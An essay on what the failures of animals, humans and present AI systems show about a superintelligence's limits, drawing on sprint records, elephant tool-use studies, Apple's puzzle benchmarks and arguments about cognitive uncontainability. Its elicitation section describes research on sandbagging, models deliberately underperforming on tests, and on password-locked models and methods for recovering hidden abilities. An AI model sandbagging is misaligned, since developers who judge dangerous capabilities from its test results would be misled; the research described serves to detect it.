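# What the failures of weaker agents show about the limits of a superintelligence

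## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Nobody has built one, so nobody can put one to the test. People who argue about what such a system could do therefore reason from agents they can observe (an agent being anything that attempts tasks: an animal, a person, a firm, a program, a robot). Much of that reasoning takes one of these forms:

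- No chimpanzee can do it, so a superintelligence could not.
- No human has done it, so a superintelligence could not.
- No present AI system does it, so a superintelligence could not.

The chimpanzee version fails when applied to a real task such as reading a map, which no chimpanzee can do but plenty of humans can. The human and AI versions sound much better, but they have the same structure. Each starts from the observed failures of one agent, the weaker one, and ends with a claim about a stronger agent. Each also leaves out the premise that whatever stopped the weaker agent would stop the stronger one too. Sometimes that premise is true. Nobody has ever sent a message faster than light, and physicists have good reasons to think that no machine will. But those reasons come from physics, and a list of failed attempts would add very little to them.

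*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes an argument close to the AI version. It argues that there are limits on what AI can do, partly because present AI agents still do significantly worse than humans on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. It also argues that the supply of reliable information from which to infer accurate predictions is limited. This second reason, if correct, applies to any agent, while the first concerns today's agents and may not hold for next year's.

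The answer matters for judging catastrophic risk because most accounts of an AI catastrophe depend on the AI having a particular ability, such as manipulating people. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that if parts of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. A real limit like this would rule out some scenarios and let people who work on safety concentrate on others. But inferring a limit only from human failures could do great harm, because people might then fail to guard against a method of causing catastrophe just because no human had made it work.

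People can also overestimate a superintelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies what might happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. It notes that discussions of this process sometimes tacitly assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then model the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. Planning against an omniscient opponent looks hopeless, though it may not be.

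### Failures and ceilings

The 100-metre sprint is a convenient example for the basic terms because everyone agrees on the task and races are timed. Usain Bolt ran it in 9.58 seconds in Berlin in August 2009, an average of about 10.4 metres per second. No human has matched that time since. The next best time listed in Men's Fitness' *100m world record* (2026) is 9.69 seconds, which Tyson Gay ran in 2009 and Yohan Blake in 2012.

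A *failure* is an observed, unsuccessful attempt at a stated task. Every sprinter who has tried to run 100 metres in under 9.58 seconds since that record was set in Berlin in 2009 has failed. Most people have never tried, so they haven't failed at it. Similarly, many of the things "no human has done" are not failures, because nobody has tried to do them.

*Inability* is a stronger notion than failure. It means lacking the capacity to do a task under any reasonable conditions of testing. Bolt won the 2008 Olympic final in 9.69 seconds. If the task had been to run under 9.6 seconds, he failed that day and succeeded a year later in Berlin. Nobody can tell from the 2008 time alone whether he lacked the capacity then or had it and did not show it. The definition also depends on which conditions count as reasonable. Bolt had a tailwind of 0.9 metres per second in Berlin, which saved him about 0.04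 seconds by one estimate reported in Men's Fitness. The rules of athletics accept a tailwind of up to 2.0 metres per second, but few tasks outside sport have such an exact rule about how much help is allowed.

An *agent ceiling* is the best that one agent, or one kind of agent, can do at a task. Bolt ran at 10.4 metres per second, so the human ceiling for sprinting is at least that high. His speed is a lower bound on the ceiling. An upper bound would be a speed that no human can exceed, and no number of races can establish one. *Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed*, which compares runners whose body masses span 11 orders of magnitude, says it is impossible to know whether any measured speed is a true maximum. It adds that one could reasonably trust only the figures for racehorses, racing dogs and elite human sprinters, presumably because people train, time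 and push these runners.

The limit on human sprinting speed, wherever exactly it lies, does not limit cheetahs or cars, and since this summer it no longer limits two-legged machines. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025, a robot named Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 21.50 seconds, less than half Bolt's speed. In August 2026 it ran 9.39 seconds in a heat, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese robot Tiangong Ultra beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* (2026). Four days later it won the final in 8.64 seconds (CNA, *Robot Olympics ends with humanoid's 8.64-second 100m*).

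An agent ceiling can be real and still be a poor guide to what the next agent can do. In 2025 the best humanoid robot needed 21.50 seconds, which may have been close to its own ceiling. Someone who concluded that humanoid robots could not outrun a human might have been right about that machine, but would have been wrong to apply its limit to all humanoid robots. Engineers can change a robot from one season to the next in ways that no coach can change a sprinter. The makers of a rival robot, Lightning, lengthened its legs by 10 centimetres ahead of the games. One quick reversal does not show that such reversals are common, and running is very different from research or persuasion.

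A *task ceiling* is the best that any agent could do at a task, so it depends on exactly how the task is defined. If the task is to cover 100 metres by any means, the outermost limit is set by the speed of light, at about a third of a microsecond. If the task is to run 100 metres on two legs, the ceiling is much lower, and nobody knows where it is. Similarly, there may be a low ceiling on predicting next month's weather, but that doesn't put a comparable ceiling on keeping people dry next month, because a roof keeps out rain whether or not anyone predicted it.

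*Headroom* is the distance between the best performance so far and the task ceiling. For the two-legged sprint, it was evidently more than 0.9 seconds in 2009, since a robot has now beaten the best time as of that year by that much. Nobody could have worked this out from the list of human times.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Ord quotes, described a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Good was comparing the machine with a single person. Later writers have used two higher standards, which are quite different from each other.

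*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind, compares a superintelligence with an organisation. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. It must do this on virtually all tasks, so programs that excel in a single domain, such as the Go player AlphaGo, do not count. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because experts with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and then use it, and no machine would ever beat them.

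Heninger and Johnson use "superintelligence" to mean something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or an arbitrarily large amount of computing power, memory and bandwidth, that still has to obey the physical laws of our universe. Nobody expects to build this idealisation, but it is useful because any limit on it also applies to everything less intelligent.

How much a human failure tells us about the limits of a superintelligence depends on which of these definitions we use. Under the definition in *From AGI to ASI*, a superintelligence can do at least what those tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years, with very few exceptions. So the fact that no human has done something is weak evidence that a superintelligence couldn't, unless humans have put in an effort on that scale, which is hundreds of thousands of expert-years on one problem. For most things that no human has done,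 nobody has tried anything like that hard. If an effort of that size did fail, it would be stronger evidence, but the question would still be open because the definition sets only a minimum, which the system might far exceed.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* defines a superintelligence as an idealised agent with no cognitive shortcomings. Under this definition, the failures of weaker agents show even less by themselves. If humans failed because they ran out of memory, patience or ideas, their failure shows nothing about the superintelligence's limits. A failure is relevant only if its cause lay outside the agent, because the information did not exist or because physics or logic ruled out the result. That cause would limit the superintelligence too, but the failure itself is at most a hint that such a cause exists.

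An argument can go wrong by confusing task ceilings with agent ceilings. Somebody may show that a machine just past the bar in *From AGI to ASI* would lack the data for some task, and conclude that no superintelligence could ever do it. Or somebody may find no law of physics against a feat and conclude that the first superintelligence will perform it. Neither conclusion follows. Ord's list of places where a process of self-improving AI could stall includes the limits of intelligence itself, the resources of a single solar system, the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, gaps in the training data, and earlier limits inherent in the AI that starts the process. Only the limits of intelligence itself are task ceilings. The rest are agent ceilings, which could matter enormously in practice, but a differently built or better supplied agent could get past them.

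From here on, "superintelligence" means what it does in *From AGI to ASI* unless stated otherwise, because that is the kind of system someone might build.

### Why headroom can be small

Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why a superintelligence could fail to do much better than humans at a task. The task may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe, where two competent players always draw. Or it may be so hard that no agent can do it well, which they call a low ceiling. Their example is weather forecasting. Simulations forecast the weather fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days their forecasts are worse than a guess from the local historical climate. Ord adds unbalanced games, which even an optimal reasoner could lose. Heninger and Johnson grant that there are undoubtedly many tasks that could be done much better than humans do them, and they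 claim a provably low ceiling only for some.

An easy task is simple to recognise because humans hardly ever fail at it, but how much room for improvement remains depends on what the score measures. Ord points out that the same progress can look finite on one scale and unbounded on another. A system that moves from 99 to 99.9 per cent correct answers gains less than one percentage point but makes a tenth as many mistakes, which is a large improvement for a task that needs a thousand correct steps in a row. A perfect score may also mean only that the test has no harder questions.

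Low ceilings are the difficult case, and the inferences from failure depend on identifying them. Everybody fails at a task with a low ceiling, but everybody also fails at a task with a high ceiling that no one has yet come near, so the failures alone don't show which kind of task it is. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence would do no better needs a further argument, such as an explanation of the failures that would apply to any agent.

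### Reasoning from below and from above

Genewein and colleagues distinguish two ways of reducing uncertainty about superintelligence. The first approaches it from below, by extrapolating from today's systems and trends. The second bounds it from above, starting from the theoretical limit of machine intelligence. The distinction is useful well beyond AI, and the sprint illustrates both approaches.

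For some fifty years, people have tried to estimate the limit from below by fitting models to world records and projecting where the records might end. *How Fast Can a Human Run?* describes one calculation on which Bolt could have cut his time from 9.58 to 9.45 seconds with no extra effort, and objects that such models have no reliable biomechanical or physiological justification. These models also cover only the agents in the data, so even a curve that closely fits human sprint times has no bearing on how fast robots could run.

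An argument from above starts with what the task demands and what the agent can supply. Usherwood and Gladman (2020) make such an argument about animals in *Why are the fastest runners of intermediate size?* A muscle can do only so much work in each contraction, which limits large animals because they need a great deal of work for every step. A muscle's instantaneous power is also limited, which holds back small animals because their feet touch the ground so briefly that they must do the work very fast. The fastest runners, such as the cheetah, are in between. Minor changes in bone geometry or posture do not remove these constraints, so the argument covers even animals that nobody has timed, which a table of records could not do. It does not cover a robot with electric motors, because its premises are about muscle.

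For AI, reasoning from below mostly means following trends. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. It is much less certain how much capability this growth will produce, and they warn that a superintelligence may be very different from anything one extrapolates today. To reason from above, they use AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates the weights as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can do better on average over all computable environments when simpler environments are given more weight. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approximate it.

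The inferences about chimpanzees, humans and present AI systems are all drawn from below, from what known agents have and haven't done. What those agents have achieved is only a lower bound on what is possible. Turning their failures into an upper bound requires a premise about the task, which has to come from above, from limits that apply to any agent. The limits that people have derived this way tend to be very loose. Genewein and colleagues list a number of them, from physics, logic and the theory of computation, but admit that the list does not easily allow predictions about whether a superintelligence could, say, cure ageing or simulate a full human brain. They conclude that nobody can reliably forecast today where the capability ceiling will lie. The gap between the lower and upper bounds is widest in rich domains, which have too many options to search and no known rule that excludes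 the outcome in question. In those domains a sceptic has little evidence besides the failures.

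## When a failure shows that an agent lacks an ability

A weaker agent's failure at a task can show something about a stronger agent only if it first shows that the weaker agent lacks the ability to do the task. Agents often fail at tasks they can do, usually for mundane reasons. The test may demand something besides the ability in question. The agent may not want the reward, may lack a tool it normally uses, or may need more time than the tester allows. The marker may make a mistake. An agent that recognises a test may also fail it on purpose. People who argue about superintelligence from such failures often assume, without noticing, that the agent couldn't do the task.

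Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, what an agent can do under favourable conditions, from *performance*, what it does in an actual situation where other things interfere. An agent lacks an ability when it lacks competence, but it can fail to perform for other reasons. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, which credits the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, gives the extreme example that blocking someone's view does not take away their capacity to read.

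### Elephants and sticks

Elephants once looked like a good example of an animal that lacks an ability. They have large brains and good memories and they use tools, but they did badly at problems that call for a sudden new solution. Chimpanzees do well at these problems. In Wolfgang Köhler's classic studies, they used boxes and sticks to get bananas that hung out of reach. Some researchers attributed the elephants' poor results to their neurons, which are larger and less densely packed than a primate's and might slow down their thinking.

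Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, gave bamboo sticks to three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington and put fruit on the far side of the bars. None of the elephants reached for the fruit with a stick. They could handle the sticks, since they used them to scratch themselves, hit the walls and pry at the doors. The researchers then moved the test outdoors and hung a branch baited with fruit overhead. This time they supplied sticks and something to stand on, a plastic cube for Kandula, a seven-year-old male, and an aluminium tub for the two females.

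For six sessions of about twenty minutes each, Kandula sniffed and reached for the fruit without solving the problem. In the seventh he rolled the cube under the branch, stood on it with his front feet and pulled the branch down. The next day he used the cube nine times. Later he fetched it from a walled passageway where he couldn't see it from the entrance, and when the researchers took it away he used a tractor tyre and a large ball instead. The sticks were there throughout the first nine sessions, but he never used one to get the food.

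Foerder and colleagues think earlier testers treated the trunk like a primate's hand. An elephant finds food by smell and touch, using the tip of its trunk. When it grips a stick, it curls the tip back and can't use either sense to find the food. This would explain why elephants use tools mainly for skin care, and why a large review of their tool use found only one case of an elephant getting food with a tool in its trunk. The explanation is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it directly and only one animal succeeded. That one success is still enough to refute the claim that elephants can't solve such problems.

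The two females never moved the tub or used a stick in their 28 combined sessions. But one of them, Kandula's mother Shanthi, had several times moved objects and stood on them to reach things as an adolescent. She must have had the ability then and may well still have had it, and nobody knows why she didn't use it. So even a better test produced a misleading failure. Kandula's record would also have misled people if the researchers had stopped after the sixth session, with about two hours of failures and no success.

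### Comparing humans with machines

In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to comparisons of humans and machines. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he argued that testers often give a task to humans and machines in different ways, so the scores may not reflect what either can do. The article also cites Hu and Frank, who showed that a task's side demands can hide a language model's abilities. For instance, a model might work out a date correctly but lose the mark because it put the month first.

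In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn that researchers tend to take humans as the reference point and then misread the machine's results. The testers who treated an elephant's trunk like a hand made much the same mistake.

People also make the opposite error and credit an agent with an ability on thin evidence. Kandula got the fruit, but it's less clear that he had an insight. He already liked to push things around, and his keepers had trained him to stand on a tub for examinations. Whether this counts as insight depends on the definition, and *The irreconcilability of insight*, a review of such claims about animals, lists very different ones. One requires the animal to build a mental scenario of how to solve the problem before it acts, while another requires only that it combine behaviours it had already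 learned.

Rooks pose the same problem. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes an experiment in which all four birds dropped stones into water to raise a floating worm within reach. They may have understood that stones raise the water level. Or they may have dropped the first stone out of habit and continued because the worm came closer, although it isn't clear that a bird would find that rewarding.

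The usual worry with AI systems is that the answers were already in the training data. People scored higher on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 AIME, but the AI models that Apple's researchers tested scored lower on the 2025 one. One explanation is that the models had seen more of the 2024 problems during training.

A success is still more informative than a failure. If an agent succeeds at a task without cheating, it can do that task, and people can only argue about what else it can do. A failure leaves open whether the agent can do even that task.

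### Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple used puzzles because of this worry about training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers could make each of the four puzzles harder by increasing its size, without changing the rules.

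| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
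| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to n | Varied by model; complete by about 30 blocks |

Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times and could use up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt. A program checked every move, and one illegal move failed the attempt. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit. They did no better when the prompt included an algorithm for the solution. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

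Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, but Apple's researchers had included such puzzles and counted every one as a failure. Lawsen also argued that long solutions don't fit into the answer. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks in Tower of Hanoi, and in another person's replication, models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, while the full list of moves would have taken about 330,000.

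The reply also had weaknesses. Lawsen ran too few trials for solid statistics, had to correct an error about how fast the token count grows, and said that the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing. The argument about length also can't explain why most models collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models misjudge how much output they have room for. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is also a textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory.

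Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version, which dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs but kept their conclusions. They pointed out that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first hundred or so of 1,023 moves, long before the model could run out of space. They also defended the ban on tools, comparing it to a mathematics teacher who already knows the answer to an integral but asks a student to solve it by hand to see whether the student understands. That's a fair reason to ban tools when testing what a model can work out by itself, but not when testing what AI systems can do in the world, where they have computers.

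Critics suspected that giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made no difference because the models already knew it. In response, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, where supplying an algorithm didn't help either. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle just tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model following it would still have to search for the solution, so the test shows little about whether models can follow a known procedure.

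Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ten trials per setting. They gave it only solvable River Crossing puzzles and found that a bigger puzzle isn't always harder. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because few sequences of moves work there. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that length could not be the obstacle, and the model still failed from about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that the token limit was not the main constraint on that puzzle.

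Lawsen was therefore right about River Crossing and mostly wrong about the Tower of Hanoi. But accuracy can collapse without any loss of ability at a particular size. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, however many disks there are. It solves a puzzle of *L* moves with probability *p*^*L*. If *p* is 99 per cent, it succeeds 73 per cent of the time with five disks, 28 per cent with seven, 8 per cent with eight and less than 1 per cent with nine. That looks a lot like a sudden barrier at eight disks, but the model is as good at each move as it was with five. This would also explain why asking for a few moves at a time didn't help, since the model still had to get the same number of moves right.

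This explanation is incomplete, because a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less working on harder puzzles. But it suggests that catching errors as they happen would help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't produce the long working of a reasoning model. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to produce one move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

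Voting helps this much because the chance of a wrong result shrinks very quickly with each extra vote of lead. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, a lead of *k* votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With *p* at 99.9 per cent and *k* at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole puzzle succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time. Without voting, the same model would have practically no chance. The calculation assumes that errors on the same move are independent. This was nearly true. In two runs over 10,000 sample moves, no move went wrong twice, although one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so their result shows that the model can carry out a plan, but not whether it can find one.

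Newer models still had trouble with these puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and report that accuracy often fell by more than half beyond a certain size. They take an abrupt fall as a sign that a model relies on pattern matching, arguing that real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually. But they also use the *p*^*L* formula and note that it leads to a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves. An abrupt fall there is therefore very weak evidence of how the model reasons.

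The Apple results support the fairly narrow conclusion that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long sequences of moves without tools or outside error correction. That may well count as an inability under those conditions, but it isn't an inability to reason. A weaker model could write out such sequences reliably once someone built a voting system around it.

### Elicitation

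Elicitation means getting a system to perform as well as it can. The easiest method is prompting, which means rewording the task or adding instructions and worked examples. Testers can also give the system tools, as Lawsen did in effect by asking for a program, or allow it more computation per answer. Extra computation makes a large difference for language models because they do much of their reasoning in writing. *Think Fast* (2026) measured models that had to answer without written reasoning. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of about three minutes under this restriction, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from under one minute to about an hour. Someone who tested the model only in this way might badly underestimate it. Still, extra computation doesn't always help. In Apple's experiments,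 the versions of models that wrote out their reasoning beat the others on medium-sized puzzles, but both failed on the large ones.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, changes the model itself, so unlike prompting, it might create an ability rather than reveal one. If a handful of examples is enough, the model probably had the ability already, but this is less certain after a very large training run.

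The hardest case for elicitation is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Sandbagging matters because developers increasingly justify releasing a model by showing that it failed tests of dangerous abilities. To test whether elicitation works, researchers build models whose hidden abilities they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) introduced the most common design, in which researchers train a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. They then fine-tune it without the password and measure how much of the lost performance comes back. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a few correct demonstrations are enough to recover the hidden ability.

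In the other common design, researchers instruct the model to do badly. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that such models consistently scored higher when researchers added random noise to them. Noise would normally be expected to make a model worse, but here it may disrupt the underperformance more than the underlying ability.

Later experiments have made elicitation look better, with some qualifications. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but that activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) used a different way of steering, which matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice reasoning in eleven password-locked models with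 between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. This method also worked on models that had learned to underperform through trial and error, a more natural way to acquire the habit, with reported figures of 95 to 101 per cent in three model families. The earlier conclusion about steering was therefore a case of mistaking the failure of one version of the method for an inability of the method in general.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had one team try to detect which of ten models were underperforming. Fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities, but the paper warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of goals it developed itself. All the underperforming models came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The team tried several promising techniques only after the game, when the problem was much easier because it already knew which models were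 underperforming.

Another drawback of fine-tuning for arguments about superintelligence is that it needs correct answers to train on, and nobody can supply these for a task that no human has ever done. Password-locked models give no evidence about such tasks either, because researchers could check the abilities hidden in them. The most reliable method of elicitation is therefore least available for the tasks where people most want to know whether a failure shows a lack of ability.

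### What a tester has to show

Before counting a failure as an inability, a tester should show that success was possible and would have been scored as one. For puzzles, the tester can easily do this by running a solver on every instance and scoring its answers with the same program. That would have caught the impossible River Crossing puzzles before anyone counted them against a model. In open-ended tasks, where no solver exists, people can at least check a sample of the failures by hand.

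The tester also needs evidence that the agent was trying. Foerder and colleagues recorded that the elephants sniffed and reached for the fruit, so they probably didn't fail for lack of hunger. Apparent effort is weaker evidence with an AI model, which could fake it, so the tester should try several methods of eliciting the ability. Those methods should already have uncovered known hidden abilities in similar models. Otherwise, if they find nothing, they may have missed an ability that the model has.

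Next, the agent should still fail when the tester changes parts of the test unrelated to the ability. A different tool changed the result for Kandula. It also helps to find where the agent goes wrong. *LEAD* (2026) makes models write down both their next move and the resulting position in Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The tester can then tell whether a model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but lost track of the board.

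The number of attempts matters more than people tend to assume. An agent that fails 25 times out of 25 could still have a true success rate as high as 11 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and one that fails ten times out of ten could have a rate as high as 26 per cent. Where a program can check the answers, a success rate of 11 per cent is useful, because it gives the agent about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

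Finally, the tester has to say which agent failed and under what conditions. GPT-4.1-mini by itself has practically no chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, but many calls to the same model, with a vote after each move, solved it perfectly. A claim that "the AI" can or can't solve the puzzle is incomplete unless it specifies whether the agent is the model alone or the whole voting system.

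## The argument that failures set no upper bound

Suppose a tester has taken all these precautions and shown that the weaker agent really lacks an ability. Concluding that a stronger agent lacks it too takes a further step, and there is a serious argument against taking it. Most of the ideas behind this argument come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. It goes like this:

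1. Whatever a weaker agent achieves is possible, so any agent that can do everything the weaker one can do will achieve at least as much.
2. A failure shows only that the strategies which the weaker agent found and carried out did not work.
3. In a rich domain, the stronger agent has strategies that the weaker one cannot list.
4. So in a rich domain, the weaker agent's failure sets no upper bound on the stronger agent.

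Successes and failures count differently because one working strategy proves that a task is possible, while proving it impossible means ruling out every strategy. Let *W* be the set of strategies open to the weaker agent, *S* the set open to the stronger one, and *v*(*x*) how well strategy *x* does. If *S* includes everything in *W*, then

max{*v*(*x*) : *x* in *S*} ≥ max{*v*(*x*) : *x* in *W*}.

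The weaker agent's results do not, however, put an upper bound on the stronger agent. That would require knowing how well the strategies in *S* but outside *W* would do, and the weaker agent never tried those.

### Predicting a better player

Chess gives Premise 3 some support. Deep Blue, an IBM program, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Anyone who could have predicted all its moves could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. But they knew that it would try to win and that it was good at winning. Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material on the website Arbital, whose page *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state of mind. The observer becomes less sure what the agent will do and more sure of the outcome.

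The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who never wrote the story he thought was important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that no one could write that story.

The page illustrates the idea with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, a spectator assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but he should expect Deep Blue to play far better. If Deep Blue makes a move that he thought very unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason he missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A weaker player can therefore have good reason to believe that a stronger one has better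 options than any he can see.

Yampolskiy (2019) turns this into a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI*. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person. The proof doesn't rule out predicting decisions at a single task, because matching an agent at one task, such as playing perfect tic-tac-toe, doesn't make a person as smart as the agent overall. Yampolskiy also accepts that people may predict such a system better than chance.

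Someone who can't predict the moves can still put a limit on the result. A spectator who has no idea where Deep Blue will move next knows that it can't win with only its king left, because a lone king can't give checkmate. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that people could use the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities even in a world dominated by AI. So Vingean uncertainty supports premise 3, but the conclusion also requires that no known rule settles whether a result is possible.

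### Options that nobody can list

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* extends the idea beyond games. An agent is cognitively uncontainable for an observer who can't hold all its possible strategies in mind. The agent is usually smarter than the observer, but it doesn't have to be. A program that is less competent than people overall might still surprise them by searching a part of the problem they handle badly. Surprise is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is more capable than the people it surprises.

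In a stronger form, the agent knows facts that the observer doesn't. The page gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool their house. They would understand a suggestion to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but if they were shown a sketch of an air conditioner, they wouldn't see why it should work. An air conditioner heats a gas by compressing it, releases the heat outdoors, and then cools the gas by letting it expand. Someone in the eleventh century doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor. Even if they had thought of the design by chance, they would have had no reason to choose it over useless ones.

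The example shows that people can't always list the strategies that will work, or recognise one when they see it. It's much less clear that it shows anything about intelligence. The engineers who invented air conditioning were probably born no cleverer than people in the eleventh century, but they had better tools and the results of centuries of experiments. *Strong uncontainability* argues that we should expect an even larger gap between humans and a superintelligence, because both sides of the historical comparison were *Homo sapiens*. That follows only if a superintelligence could also get the knowledge it needed. It might infer a lot that people have missed in existing data, but it might also have to run experiments, some of which take a long time however clever the experimenter is.

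*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) suggests the gap might be permanent. It argues that human cognitive abilities are extraordinarily limited and asks whether human mathematics, which people formulate in human language, is deeply limited too. If so, some strategies might never appear on any list people could write. This claim is hard to support with examples, because anyone who named such a strategy would have conceived of it.

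### Rich domains and tic-tac-toe

How far premise 3 holds depends on the domain. A domain is rich only if (1) the agent can't search its options effectively, because there are too many with too little pattern among them, and (2) no known rule excludes the outcome.

Tic-tac-toe fails the first condition. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, so a simple program can check every possible game and confirm that a player who makes no mistakes never loses. A child who has learned to play without mistakes can therefore be certain of at least a draw against a superintelligence. In this case, a weak player can work out a firm upper bound on a much stronger agent. But the bound comes from checking every option, not from anyone's record of failed attempts to win. Without that check, even a million drawn games would not rule out that the next opponent could find a way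 to win.

Turning lead into gold fails the second condition. A chemist could never try every possible recipe, but doesn't need to. *Strong uncontainability* points out that chemists know the rules of their subject precisely and know why those rules hold, so even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to make gold from lead with non-radioactive chemicals. Centuries of failure by alchemists didn't establish this. Anyone who concluded from those failures that lead can't be turned into gold by any means would have been wrong, because physicists have since done it, in minute amounts, with a particle accelerator.

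*Strong uncontainability* gives the Fermi paradox as another possible source of upper bounds. The paradox is the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. If faster-than-light travel to new places were possible, the puzzle would be harder to explain, because other civilisations could have reached Earth more easily. The evidence is weak, as the page acknowledges, and there is none if no other civilisations exist. But unlike the evidence from chimpanzees and humans, it could include the failures of agents far more capable than any on Earth.

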